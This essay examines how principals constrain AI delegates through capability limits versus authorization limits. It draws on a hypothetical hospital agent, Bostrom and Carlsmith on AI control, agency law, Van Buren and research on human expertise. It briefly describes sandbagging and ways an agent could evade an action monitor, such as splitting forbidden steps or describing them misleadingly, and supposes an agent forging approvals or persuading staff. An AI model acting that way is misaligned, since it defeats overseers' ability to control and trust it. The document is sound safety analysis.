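# Limiting what an AI delegate can do and limiting what it is permitted to do

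## Delegates, principals and the question of limits

In delegation, one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the delegate, who acts on the principal's behalf. A patient delegates to a surgeon, a client to a lawyer, and the owners of a company to its managers. In the last two years or so, people have also begun to delegate long pieces of work to AI systems, which has renewed interest in the old problem of how a principal keeps a delegate within bounds. Broadly, the principal can do this in two ways, by limiting what the delegate is able to do or by limiting what it is permitted to do.

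People delegate because they lack time or because they lack skill, and the second case is much riskier. A shopkeeper who pays someone to add up the day's receipts can add them up himself if he suspects a mistake. A patient cannot check her surgeon's work this way. She went to him because he knows things she does not, so she has trouble telling a necessary operation from a needless one. The gap in skill that makes a delegate worth hiring also makes him harder to check, so a dishonest surgeon could cheat her, and an honest one could make a mistake that neither of them notices.

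*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes how an honest mistake can escape notice when a machine is more capable than its overseers. Suppose the machine does its best to explain a plan before it acts. The plan may have far too many consequences to list, so the machine has to summarize them, and a person will catch a ruinous detail only if the summary includes it. The machine will include that detail only if it has some sign that people might object. If it has misunderstood what people want and doesn't suspect it, the explanation will not help them.

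Watching the machine also takes a person's time, because someone has to be there to give instructions and consent. A daily check on a machine that did a vast number of tasks in between would take little effort, but a person who had to understand every decision would slow the machine drastically, and closely watched systems might then lose out to unwatched ones. This reasoning is speculative and concerns hypothetical machines, though companies can now measure the burden of watching.

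### Some terms from AI

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that determine what it produces, and training adjusts them. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model is trained to predict text from nearly every field. It therefore gains some grasp of both contract law and organic chemistry, even though the developer may not have wanted both. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model further, on a smaller set of examples or on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions, for example, or declines certain requests. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that whoever deploys the model places before every conversation, without changing the weights.

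A *tool* is any software that the model can operate, such as a web browser or a purchasing system. Researchers have no agreed definition of an *agent*. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, describes the change from chatbots to agents as a change from consultation to delegation. A chatbot's user asks for advice or information, while an agent's user hands over a task of many steps, which the system carries out by inspecting files, running commands and altering documents.

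A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. None exists, but much of the older work on delegation to machines was written with one in mind.

### Genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two useful types of delegate. A *genie* is an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world, in pursuit of aims that may be broad and long-term. A genie told to restock a pharmacy does so once. A sovereign in charge of the pharmacy works out when to restock, from whom, and whether another supplier would be better next year.

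The genie looks safer than the sovereign because its principal can reconsider after every command, but how much safer is debatable. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom draws only a fine line between the two. A single command can be as open-ended as "keep this pharmacy stocked until 2040". A genie that answers to one person also carries whatever danger that person poses. Bostrom also holds that each type could more or less emulate the other, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately achieve.

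If the powers are the same, the difference must lie in the scope of the authorization (the range of acts it covers) and in the points at which the delegate must stop and ask. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, emphasizes scope by describing a genie as an advanced AI that pursues a series of limited-scope goals from its user. A sovereign can also have modest aims, and the reading-group guide points out that an AI with an office job and no ambition to control the world would count as one.

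Real systems fall at various points between constant command and no command at all. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts them by the user's role, from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

### A hospital's medicine supply

A hospital might put an AI agent in charge of its medicine supply. The agent is a language model that can read stock counts, place orders with wholesalers, and write entries in the system where doctors record prescriptions, because it has to mark which drugs have run short. Its mandate, the standing authorization that defines its purpose and the limits of its powers, is to keep the wards supplied. It must ask the chief pharmacist before placing any order over $20,000, and it may not prescribe.

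In Bostrom's terms this is a small sovereign, since it buys without daily instructions. The chief pharmacist is an approver for the large orders and an observer for the rest.

One of the limits on the agent is a capability limit, a limit on what it could bring about if it tried its hardest. The cabinet for opioids opens only to a nurse's badge, and the agent has no badge and no connection to the lock. It cannot open the cabinet, whatever its instructions allow. (It could try to talk a nurse into opening it, which is a reason not to take such limits for absolute.)

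The ban on prescribing is an authorization limit, a rule about what the agent may do that leaves its abilities unchanged. The model learned a good deal of pharmacology in pretraining and has write access to the prescription system, so it could enter a drug and a dose for a patient, quite possibly a sensible dose. The only things stopping it are an instruction in its system prompt and whatever fine-tuning has done to make it follow such instructions.

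The spending cap can easily change from a rule into a capability limit. As long as the ordering software accepts orders of any size, the $20,000 cap is only a rule. If the hospital sets the software to reject larger orders that lack the pharmacist's code, the cap becomes a capability limit, even though the wording of the mandate stays the same.

Before the agent, a stock clerk did this job and was not allowed to prescribe either. But the clerk had never studied pharmacology and would have had little idea what to prescribe.

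### How much agents do with little supervision

The hospital is invented, but agents already work fairly freely elsewhere, especially at the companies that build them. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which an AI leads when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found that none of the measured work reached the top level, where the AI identifies a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without anyone's involvement. Anthropic rated itself using its own internal messages and documents, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution.

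Software did most of the supervision on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time. A monitor checked each action before the agent could execute it, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

Use of AI agents is more uneven outside the AI companies. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex had more than five times as many weekly users at the start of June 2026 as at the start of January. Over the same months, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at 25.6%, and adds that a model made the estimates from a 0.1% sample of individual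 users. Still, fewer than 1% of individuals who used either ChatGPT or Codex in a given four weeks used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users with organizational accounts. Task size also shows only how much people delegate, not how closely they supervise the work.

Anthropic's study from February 2026 has more direct evidence of how closely people watch, because it covers what users of the coding agent Claude Code did while the agent ran. By default, the user approves each action by hand. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, against 5% for newer users. So experienced users more often stopped approving each step, but they still watched the agent and stepped in when something seemed to be going wrong.

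The median run lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. More troublingly, among businesses that build their own agents on Claude, people seemed less involved in harder tasks. A person appeared to have some part in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see any human review further downstream, so the true figures may be higher.

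Part of the reason is the volume of agent work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents that employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of useful work, and agents are often idle. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that they spend around 80% of session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives the 80% as a share of delays, which is a weaker claim. On either reading, human attention is the scarce resource, much as the reading-group guide expected, and a company that wants more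 from its agents has a clear incentive to let them ask for input less often.

Other firms are also drawn to letting AI act with less oversight, though some have recently pulled back. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five types of AI, more than half said the systems their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or can finish whole processes with no human approval. The managers were reporting what they believe is running, and they may be mistaken. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, a quarter reported some loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

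Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports a shift in the opposite direction in VentureBeat's surveys of firms that deploy agents. The share of respondents that either let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who responded, and more than half of the firms were still willing to let agents make some changes without human review.

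### Two questions about limits

The hospital's agent acts within defined rules without routine review. Without review, those rules are authorization limits with very little to enforce them. Human experts have always worked under such rules too, in the form of licenses, contracts and mandates, but their abilities usually limited them as well. A surgeon, for example, is not permitted to design bridges and also lacks the skill to do so.

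Both limited skill and limited permission have restrained human experts, but it is unclear how much each contributed. If permission contributed most, an AI delegate poses a fairly familiar problem, and principals can draw on long experience of writing and enforcing rules. But narrow skill may have put most forbidden acts out of experts' reach, unnoticed, before any rule applied. If so, the record of human delegation makes written permission look more effective than it was. The central question is then whether authorization alone can restrain a delegate with general capabilities, which could do nearly everything its principal forbids.

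## What a delegate can do, may do and is disposed to do

F (for "feasible") is the set of acts the delegate could carry out if it tried its hardest, and P is the set of acts its principal permits. The hospital's supply agent can enter a prescription but isn't permitted to, so that act is in F but not in P. A capability limit shrinks F, whereas an authorization limit shrinks P and leaves F unchanged.

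The sets are useful only if the acts are described in enough detail. "Placing an order" is too coarse for the hospital, because P includes a $25,000 order with the chief pharmacist's approval but not the same order without it. F also includes whatever the delegate can bring about in several steps. If the agent could persuade a nurse to unlock the opioid cabinet, getting the cabinet opened would be in F.

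P can be hard to determine, since no principal writes out everything a delegate may do. It roughly corresponds to "actual authority" in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law on delegation. A delegate has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that the principal wants him to do it. This covers acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's aims. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts, gives the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes. He hardly needs separate permission to pick up a half-inch socket, but the request does not authorize him to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Similarly, the hospital's agent may email a wholesaler about a late delivery even if nobody mentioned emails, but it may not lease a warehouse.

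### The four combinations

An act can be in both sets, in one of them or in neither.

| | The agent may do it | The agent may not do it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can do it** | Order $3,000 of saline | Enter a prescription |
| **The agent cannot do it** | Buy from an approved wholesaler whose site it has no login for | Take opioids from the locked cabinet |

Ordering saline is the kind of work the hospital wants done. Purchases that the agent is permitted to make but can't are a nuisance that the hospital can fix by getting it a login.

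As long as the lock holds and nobody opens the cabinet for the agent, the ban on taking opioids adds no protection. A clean record under those conditions is also no evidence that the agent obeys rules, because it has had no chance to take the opioids.

Prescribing is possible but forbidden, so it belongs to the set F ∖ P ("F without P"). The acts in this set are the only ones restricted by authorization alone. If the agent disregarded its mandate entirely, the lock would still keep it out of the cabinet, but nothing would stop it from prescribing.

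Now suppose the hospital switches to a more capable model and leaves the mandate alone. F grows while P stays the same, so every newly feasible act that the mandate does not permit goes into F ∖ P. If the old model could not forge a convincing email from the chief pharmacist approving a large order but the new one can, the ban on forging approvals starts to matter. For a delegate that could do anything, F ∖ P would contain everything its principal forbids. The number of acts in the set is a poor measure of danger, though, because a thousand ways to misfile a delivery note matter less than one lethal prescription.

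### How a rule restrains a delegate

A rule keeps a delegate from a forbidden act only if the delegate accepts it, or if someone punishes breaches or builds a barrier that makes them impossible.

A delegate that accepts a rule follows it even when nobody is watching and it would gain by breaking it. It might think the rule is a good one, respect the principal's right to make it, or simply be in the habit of doing as it is told. All of these concern the delegate's disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. Political theorists have long disputed how far acceptance can hold without any threat behind it.

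Punishment can restrain even a delegate that doesn't accept the rule. It works roughly when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose a clerk could make $500 by selling a box of the hospital's medicine, with a one-in-ten chance of losing a job worth $40,000 to him. He stands to lose $4,000 on average, so he has a good reason not to steal the box even if he has no scruples about it. The calculation assumes that someone can detect the theft and that the clerk cares about his job, and it is much less clear what an AI agent would have to lose.

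Bostrom suggested an answer for a hypothetical AI, and the philosopher John Danaher summarizes it for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The developers would build the AI to value secret strings of numbers above all else. They would generate these reward tokens in advance, hand them over one at a time, and destroy them if the AI tried to seize them. The first token would give the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could get, the next would give it 99% of what remained, and so on, so it would always care far more about the next token than about all the later ones together. If disloyalty always carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and loyalty kept that risk below 1%, the AI would do best to stay loyal. It could expect to get most of the later tokens anyway, so a long scheme to secure more of them would not be worth the added risk.

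Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. The AI might come to distrust the people who hand out the tokens and take dangerous precautions against them. Those people might also be unable to tell whether the AI's work was good for them, just as a patient might be unable to judge her surgeon's work.

A gate removes the forbidden act from F. Once the hospital's ordering software enforces the spending cap, the agent's attitude to the cap makes no difference, unless the agent is capable enough to get around the software. But a gate can only distinguish acts by what it can check. The software can check the size of an order and whether it carries the pharmacist's code, but not whether the agent chose a wholesaler for its low prices or because its sales emails were persuasive. A rule against favoritism therefore has to rely on acceptance or punishment.

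### Capability control and motivation control

Writers on AI risk usually divide the subject differently. Bostrom distinguishes *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes what it wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, another guide from the reading group on his book, lists several forms of capability control. Boxing reduces the AI's contact with the outside world, and stunting limits its faculties or its information. Bostrom doubts that a stunted AI could be both safe and useful. Tripwires are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if the AI crosses some boundary. The list also includes incentives, such as the reward tokens.

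Danaher finds the place of incentives in the list confusing, because they seem to overlap with motivation selection. Incentives are also not capability limits in the sense used here, because an AI that faces a penalty for an act can still perform it.

Motivation selection also comes in several forms, which Danaher describes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). In direct specification, the developer programs rules into the AI as its motives, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In indirect normativity, the developer gives the AI a procedure for working out its own standards. Augmentation starts with a being that already has decent motives, such as a human, and makes it more intelligent.

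The remaining form, domesticity, comes closest to a mandate. The developer tries to create an AI that is motivated to confine itself to "acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". A mandate, however, is a text that a principal can give to any delegate, whatever that delegate wants. If the hospital gave the same instructions to a conscientious agent and a hostile one, P would be the same for both, but the results would probably be very different.

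The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar pair of terms, *option control* and *motivation control*, for shaping an AI's options and its motivations in desirable ways. Carlsmith's earlier essay *How might we solve the alignment problem* explains that an AI's options come from its capabilities combined with its environment. At the extreme, option control would prevent an AI from seizing power whatever its motives, and motivation control would prevent this whatever its options. Many cases fall between these extremes, as when an employee is averse to stealing, her employer makes theft difficult and the law makes it unattractive.

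Carlsmith uses "option" to mean what would actually happen if the AI acted in a certain way, so option control is broader than shrinking F. A fine, for example, changes what happens after a theft without making the theft impossible. The two schemes apply to the hospital's measures roughly as follows.

| Measure | In Bostrom's terms | In Carlsmith's terms | Effect on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lock on the opioid cabinet | Capability control | Option control | Shrinks it |
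| A penalty for prescribing | Capability control, as an incentive | Option control | None |
| Training the agent to keep to its mandate | Motivation selection | Motivation control | None |
| A written ban on prescribing, with nothing behind it | Neither | Neither | None |

The written ban marks the limit of what the agent may do (P). It fits neither scheme because it changes neither what the agent can do nor what it is disposed to do. A disposition or some outside force must make the agent stop at that limit.

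Adding a ban to a system prompt changes what a model does, but only because fine-tuning has already made the model likely to follow such instructions. For a model that has only been pretrained, the ban would be just more text to continue.

### The best-effort test

A principal often sees only that a delegate doesn't do something, and can easily mistake unwillingness for inability. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the delegate would still fail if it tried its hardest, in which case the limit is one of capability. If it could succeed simply by deciding to, only its disposition or its fear of the consequences is holding it back.

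A withheld password is a fairly easy case of an access limit, which is a capability limit in the agent's surroundings. If the hospital never gives the agent the password to its payroll system, and the password is long and random, the agent won't guess it however hard it tries. But the limit fails the test if the agent can read the password in a shared file, or if the help desk will reset it for anyone who asks.

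Suppose instead that the developer has fine-tuned the model to decline whenever someone asks it to choose a dose. The model's knowledge of pharmacology may still be in its weights, and it might give the same dose if asked to mark a student's exam. In that case the trained refusal is a disposition, however reliable it is.

A practical way to judge whether a model can do something it never attempts is to see how much prompting or training is needed to get the behavior. If rewording the request is enough to produce expert advice on doses, the model already had the ability. The same is probably true if a little further fine-tuning is enough. If the model needs the equivalent of a pharmacology course, the extra training probably taught it something new. There is no sharp line between these cases, so it will sometimes be unclear whether an ability was hidden or absent.

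A filter is a separate program that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. A filter on users' requests might block a nurse's request for a prescription, but it would not stop the agent from prescribing on its own initiative. A filter on the agent's actions, like the monitor on Anthropic's internal platform, could stop that, though the agent might get past it by splitting a forbidden step into several that look harmless or by giving a misleading description of what it is doing.

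Even a good filter can fail against a persistent agent. If a filter catches 99% of disguised attempts and the agent makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The filter works much better if someone shuts the agent down the first time it is caught. The number of actions a filter blocks in ordinary use is weak evidence of how well it would stop a persistent agent, because most of the agents may not have been trying to evade it.

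A delegate that really lacks knowledge can't make up for it by trying harder, at least for a while. The hospital's old stock clerk could not have worked out a safe dose of a blood thinner, however hard he concentrated. But with a login for the prescription system, he could have typed in a random number, so entering a dangerous prescription would have been within F for him even though entering a sound one was not. Ignorance therefore prevents misuse that takes skill, but not blunders or crude sabotage.

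A delegate can also learn what it doesn't know, so F depends on how much time it has. The clerk could have qualified as a pharmacist after some years of study, whereas an AI agent with a web browser may be able to find the information it lacks in minutes.

Feigned inability is the most awkward case. A clerk who wants to avoid the annual stocktake might claim that he can't work the new software. He could if he tried his best, but his employer sees only the effort he chooses to make. An AI might likewise do badly on purpose when people test its abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

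For this reason, the best-effort test is better as a definition than as a procedure. A delegate's success shows that the act is in F, but a failure may mean that the delegate was unable, wasn't trying, or wasn't asked in the right way. Failed attempts alone therefore can't fully prove that F is small. A principal has stronger evidence when it can inspect the obstacle itself. The hospital's engineers, for example, can check that the agent has no connection to the cabinet's lock without needing the agent's cooperation.

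### Apparent authority

The law has long recognized that a delegate can have powers he isn't permitted to use. An employee without permission to sign contracts can sometimes bind his company to one. Nolo's legal dictionary entry *Apparent authority* gives the example of an employee who presents a customer with a contract on company stationery. If the customer believes the employee has the authority to sign, the company is bound.

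Lawyers call this power *apparent authority*. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the delegate reasonably believes, and apparent authority on what the outsider reasonably believes. Either belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency* emphasizes that the alleged delegate's own acts are never enough to establish apparent agency, so a stranger can't bind a company just by claiming to work for it.

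Courts don't always find it enough that an outsider believed someone had authority to act for another person. In the New Jersey case *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone*, a child broke his leg at a trampoline park after someone other than his parent signed a waiver. The park argued that it had reasonably believed this person could sign on the parent's behalf. The appeals court held that, on the record before it, the park was not entitled as a matter of law to enforce the waiver on that basis.

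If the hospital's buyer were a person with a $20,000 cap, and he placed a $60,000 order with a wholesaler that had dealt with him for years and knew nothing of the cap, the hospital might well have to pay. It could discipline him afterwards, but the order would stand. (The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons, so a court might have to reason differently about a software agent.)

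The hospital could reduce this risk by telling its wholesalers about the cap. A wholesaler that knew of it could hardly claim to reasonably believe that the buyer was free to ignore it. According to Open Casebook, a principal may be liable if it knows that an outsider is mistaken about a delegate's authority and takes no reasonable steps to correct the mistake. Notifying the wholesalers removes a legal power from the buyer's F, which a stricter clause in his employment contract would not do.

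### Gates and purposes in *Van Buren*

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) on the difference between keeping someone out of a database and forbidding him to use it for certain purposes. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a license plate in a police database in return for about $5,000, offered by a man who was taking part in an FBI sting. Van Buren logged in with his own valid credentials, though he knew from his training that he was not allowed to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to obtain information by exceeding one's authorized access to a computer.

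The Court reversed the judgment, six to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access when he obtains information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to him, such as particular files or databases. He does not do so by obtaining, for an improper reason, information that is otherwise available to him. In the majority's illustration, someone with access to "Folder Y" doesn't violate this provision by opening it for a prohibited purpose, but he does if he takes information from "Folder X", to which he has no access. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry.

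The majority relied mainly on the statute's wording and structure, but was also troubled by the implications of the government's reading. Under that reading, an employee could lawfully open a file to prepare for a meeting, then break the law by opening it again to help write a job application to a competitor. Since employers commonly restrict work computers to business use, millions of people who sent personal emails from them would also be criminals.

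The Court's gates do not correspond exactly to capability limits. In a footnote, the majority left open whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. EFF, a digital-rights group, calls the footnote a bit odd because most of the opinion seems to point toward technological barriers. If a policy can close a gate, a folder might be legally off-limits even though nothing technical prevents access to it.

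Van Buren's paid search used the same login and the same kind of query as a legitimate one. An ordinary access control could not have blocked one and allowed the other, because they differed only in his reason for searching. The department's rule therefore depended on officers accepting it or fearing punishment, and the Court's decision removed one possible punishment. The majority still agreed that he had plainly flouted his department's policy, so the search remained impermissible.

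The hospital has rules of both kinds. It could turn the ban on prescribing into a capability limit by dividing the agent's write access to the prescription system, so that the agent can mark a drug as out of stock but cannot enter a dose. It is harder to do the same with a rule that the agent may read the wards' usage records only to forecast demand, because an agent that wanted to tell a wholesaler which drugs the hospital desperately needed could begin with the same query.

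## Why human experts were held by both kinds of limit

Human experts could break only some of the rules that applied to them, largely because their skill was narrow. People learn slowly, skill in one field helps little in another, and an expert's time is limited. Most experts also need other people and their equipment for much of their work.

### Years of training for each field

Economists call part of this the *burden of knowledge*. People are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate, so as a field advances, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or specializing more narrowly. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) found signs that inventors were doing both.

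Jones studied 2.1 million patents that the U.S. patent office granted between 1975 and 1999, and found birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors through a public-records website. After 1985, inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team behind a patent grew from 1.73 people in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the period. To measure specialization, Jones checked how often inventors who worked alone switched between 414 fields from one patent to the next. The probability of a switch fell by about 6% per decade.

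Jones acknowledges that the inventors with known ages were not a random sample. An inventor might also stay in one field because it pays well, not because he would fail elsewhere. Still, the probability of switching fell in 34 of 36 broad technology categories, and solo inventors switched less often when their patents built on a larger tree of earlier patents.

Jones's model shows why people specialize more as knowledge deepens. The time an education takes is (bD)^ε, where D is the depth of knowledge in an area, b is the breadth of the part that someone learns, and ε is a positive constant. If D doubles and people spend no longer in education, b has to halve. The patents fit this fairly well. In 31 of the 36 categories, inventors typically first patented at about 29, whether they worked on furniture or on nuclear technology. The deeper fields apparently didn't keep people in education much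 longer, but they did have more specialists and larger teams. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors each, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

### How little one skill helps with another

Long training in one field would restrict people less if it also made them good at others. Psychologists call this effect *transfer*. Transfer is near when the two fields are closely related, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far when they are not, as when it helps with Chinese.

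*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, a 1901 paper by the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth, describes an experiment in which six people estimated the areas of paper shapes, practiced on rectangles, and then repeated the first test. During practice they saw the true area after each guess. One person's average error on the practice rectangles fell to 0.4 square centimeters. Without the answers, the same person was off by 4.1 square centimeters on similar rectangles and by 7.9 on other shapes, such as triangles and circles. Two of the six got worse at the other shapes.

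Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably carries over only where two tasks share "identical elements". The person who improved most on the other shapes had learned to correct for a constant error, a habit useful for any shape.

Six people is a tiny sample, but there is now much more evidence. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies. They covered 332 samples and 21,968 participants in studies of memory training, learning music or chess, and playing video games. Across all the memory-training studies, the trained groups gained 0.12 standard deviations more than the untrained ones on distant tasks such as reasoning, or about two points on a test scaled like an IQ test.

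Even this small gain was probably not real. Some of it could have come from participants' expectations, and some from a tendency to publish only successful studies. When Sala and colleagues corrected for publication bias and counted only studies whose comparison group also did something mentally demanding, the gain on distant tasks fell to 0.01. The gain on other memory tasks was still 0.19, so near transfer seems to occur.

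In a more hopeful article, 48 researchers disagree, expecting different kinds of training to have different effects. Gobet and Sala argue in reply, in *Cognitive training*, that the results differ no more than they would by chance. In their corrected figures, the far-transfer effects of the various programs all lie between −0.03 and 0.02.

None of these programs resembles ten years of medical training, so they are only indirect evidence about experts. Sala and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts perform significantly worse even when they move to another branch of their own field. Scientists' work also seems to have less impact as they move away from their earlier topics. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the study that documented this, mentions other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes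 in what journals prefer.

Some people excel in several fields, which Sala and colleagues attribute to a general ability to learn faster. So an able person with enough time can broaden her skills, but she has to learn most of each new field separately.

### Hours, colleagues and equipment

Even within his own field, an expert can do only so much in a week. A pharmacist would need more than eight 40-hour weeks to falsify 10,000 prescriptions at two minutes each. He would also have to do his usual work during that time, or someone would become suspicious.

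Most experts need other people too. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. A surgeon needs an operating room and the help of an anesthetist and nurses, any of whom may refuse to take part in an operation that looks wrong.

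This dependence is a weaker limit than a lack of skill, because an expert can hire or deceive the people he needs. But any accomplice might report him, and anyone he deceives might notice. Large crimes that need many kinds of expertise are therefore hard to keep secret.

### What each limit added

Suppose a hospital employs a pharmacist who wants to steal from it. Her skills are narrow and she doesn't know how to move money out of its investment accounts, so the rule against touching them adds very little protection.

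But she has a key to the opioid cabinet, and she knows which drugs are valuable and how much might go missing before anyone noticed. There, the hospital relies on the limits of her permission, which lets her dispense the drugs but not sell them, and on whatever makes her respect those limits.

Limits on permission also restrain a loyal pharmacist who overestimates her own skill. A patient might show her a rash that she is fairly sure she recognizes, because she has dispensed creams for similar rashes for years. She can offer a diagnosis, but not a reliable one. A rule that sends the patient to a doctor can prevent her mistake even though she means well, and professional licenses set many such limits in advance.

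Narrow skill limited what experts could do far outside their fields, whatever their intentions, while permission mattered most inside the field and at its edge. Narrow skill also helped to enforce permission. A pharmacist who knows how to take opioids without attracting attention usually doesn't know how to alter the hospital's computer logs. That makes her more likely to get caught, which gives her a reason to obey the rules of pharmacy. The risk of getting caught would be less of a deterrent to an AI delegate with both skills.

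### The argument from the human record

One optimistic argument about AI is that hospitals, banks and governments have long given experts a great deal of power under written mandates, and the experts have mostly kept to them, so AI delegates with similar mandates should too. This assumes that the experts did mostly keep to their mandates, that they did so because of the mandates, and that the same conditions apply to AI.

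People plausibly kept to their mandates most of the time, but this is hard to prove because principals can count only the breaches they discover. The search Sergeant Van Buren ran for money, for example, was part of an FBI sting, and the same search for a real customer might have gone unnoticed.

The claim that they held *because* they were mandates is weaker, since a record of good behavior can largely reflect inability. Suppose a hospital forbids a clerk 1,000 different acts, and he lacks the skill or access for 950 of them. Over his career he commits five of the other 50. He has kept 99.5% of the rules, but only 90% of those he was able to break. A delegate that could do all 1,000 acts and broke rules at the same 10% rate would commit 100 of them. These numbers are invented for illustration, and a real delegate would be more tempted by some acts than by others.

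Insiders are a better test, because their employers hired them for the very skills they would need to do harm. An anesthetist could kill a patient on almost any working day and might be able to pass the death off as a complication. Bank staff who maintain the computer systems can often see customers' accounts. Lack of skill can't explain why these people mostly seem to behave well. Their cases are also important, because the worst things a surgeon could do are mostly surgical. The optimist might say that if people can be trusted in such cases, narrow skill was never the main safeguard.

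This reply shows that people who can do serious harm don't need to be physically prevented from doing it. It is less clear that their mandates are what restrains them. An anesthetist doesn't need a contract clause forbidding her to murder her patients. She would almost certainly be horrified by the idea, and if she weren't, the prospect of prison would still give her a reason not to do it. Her mandate matters more on questions where conscience gives little guidance, such as whether she may change a colleague's treatment plan without asking him.

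Insiders also had other human limits. Their time was limited, and colleagues often watched them work. Many had trained for years, which gave their teachers time to notice and remove some dishonest trainees. Most could do great harm in only one field. Their good behavior is therefore evidence of how mandates work together with these conditions, not of how they work alone.

Some of the conditions don't carry over to AI. A language model doesn't have to choose a single field as a person does. Many copies of a model can work at once, and a flaw in one copy's disposition is likely to be in the others too, whereas one pharmacist's dishonesty is little evidence that another is dishonest. Punishment may also mean little to an AI.

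A developer can train a model to respect its permissions and run the same test on it thousands of times, which no hospital can do with an anesthetist. Experiments on AI agents are therefore better evidence of how well they keep to their permissions than the record of human delegates is. That record is also least reassuring for delegates that are hard to compel, such as armies.

### The Coalfire arrests

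Clients hire penetration testers to break into buildings or computer systems and report the weaknesses they find. Testers need much the same skills as burglars or criminal hackers, and clients want them to be good at it. Only a written scope, which specifies the targets they may attack and the means they may use, separates the job from the crime.

In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire Labs, a Colorado security firm, to test the physical and network security of the state's courts. Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff* reports that the contract covered five court buildings. The written rules allowed physical attacks, including picking locks, as long as the testers did no significant damage, according to a summary of *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

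On September 11, 2019, local law enforcement arrested two Coalfire employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, at the Dallas County Courthouse. They spent about 20 hours in jail and faced charges of third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, with bail of $100,000. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespassing and dropped them on January 30, 2020, as reported in KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020).

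The dispute was over who could give permission. The state's judicial branch had signed the contract, but the building was a county courthouse, and local law enforcement continued to allege that the testers had acted illegally. State legislators were angry at judicial officials. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributes the arrests to miscommunication between local law enforcement and the judicial branch. Calling the sheriff beforehand might well have prevented the arrests, but it would have settled the dispute only if the county had agreed that the state courts could authorize a break-in there.

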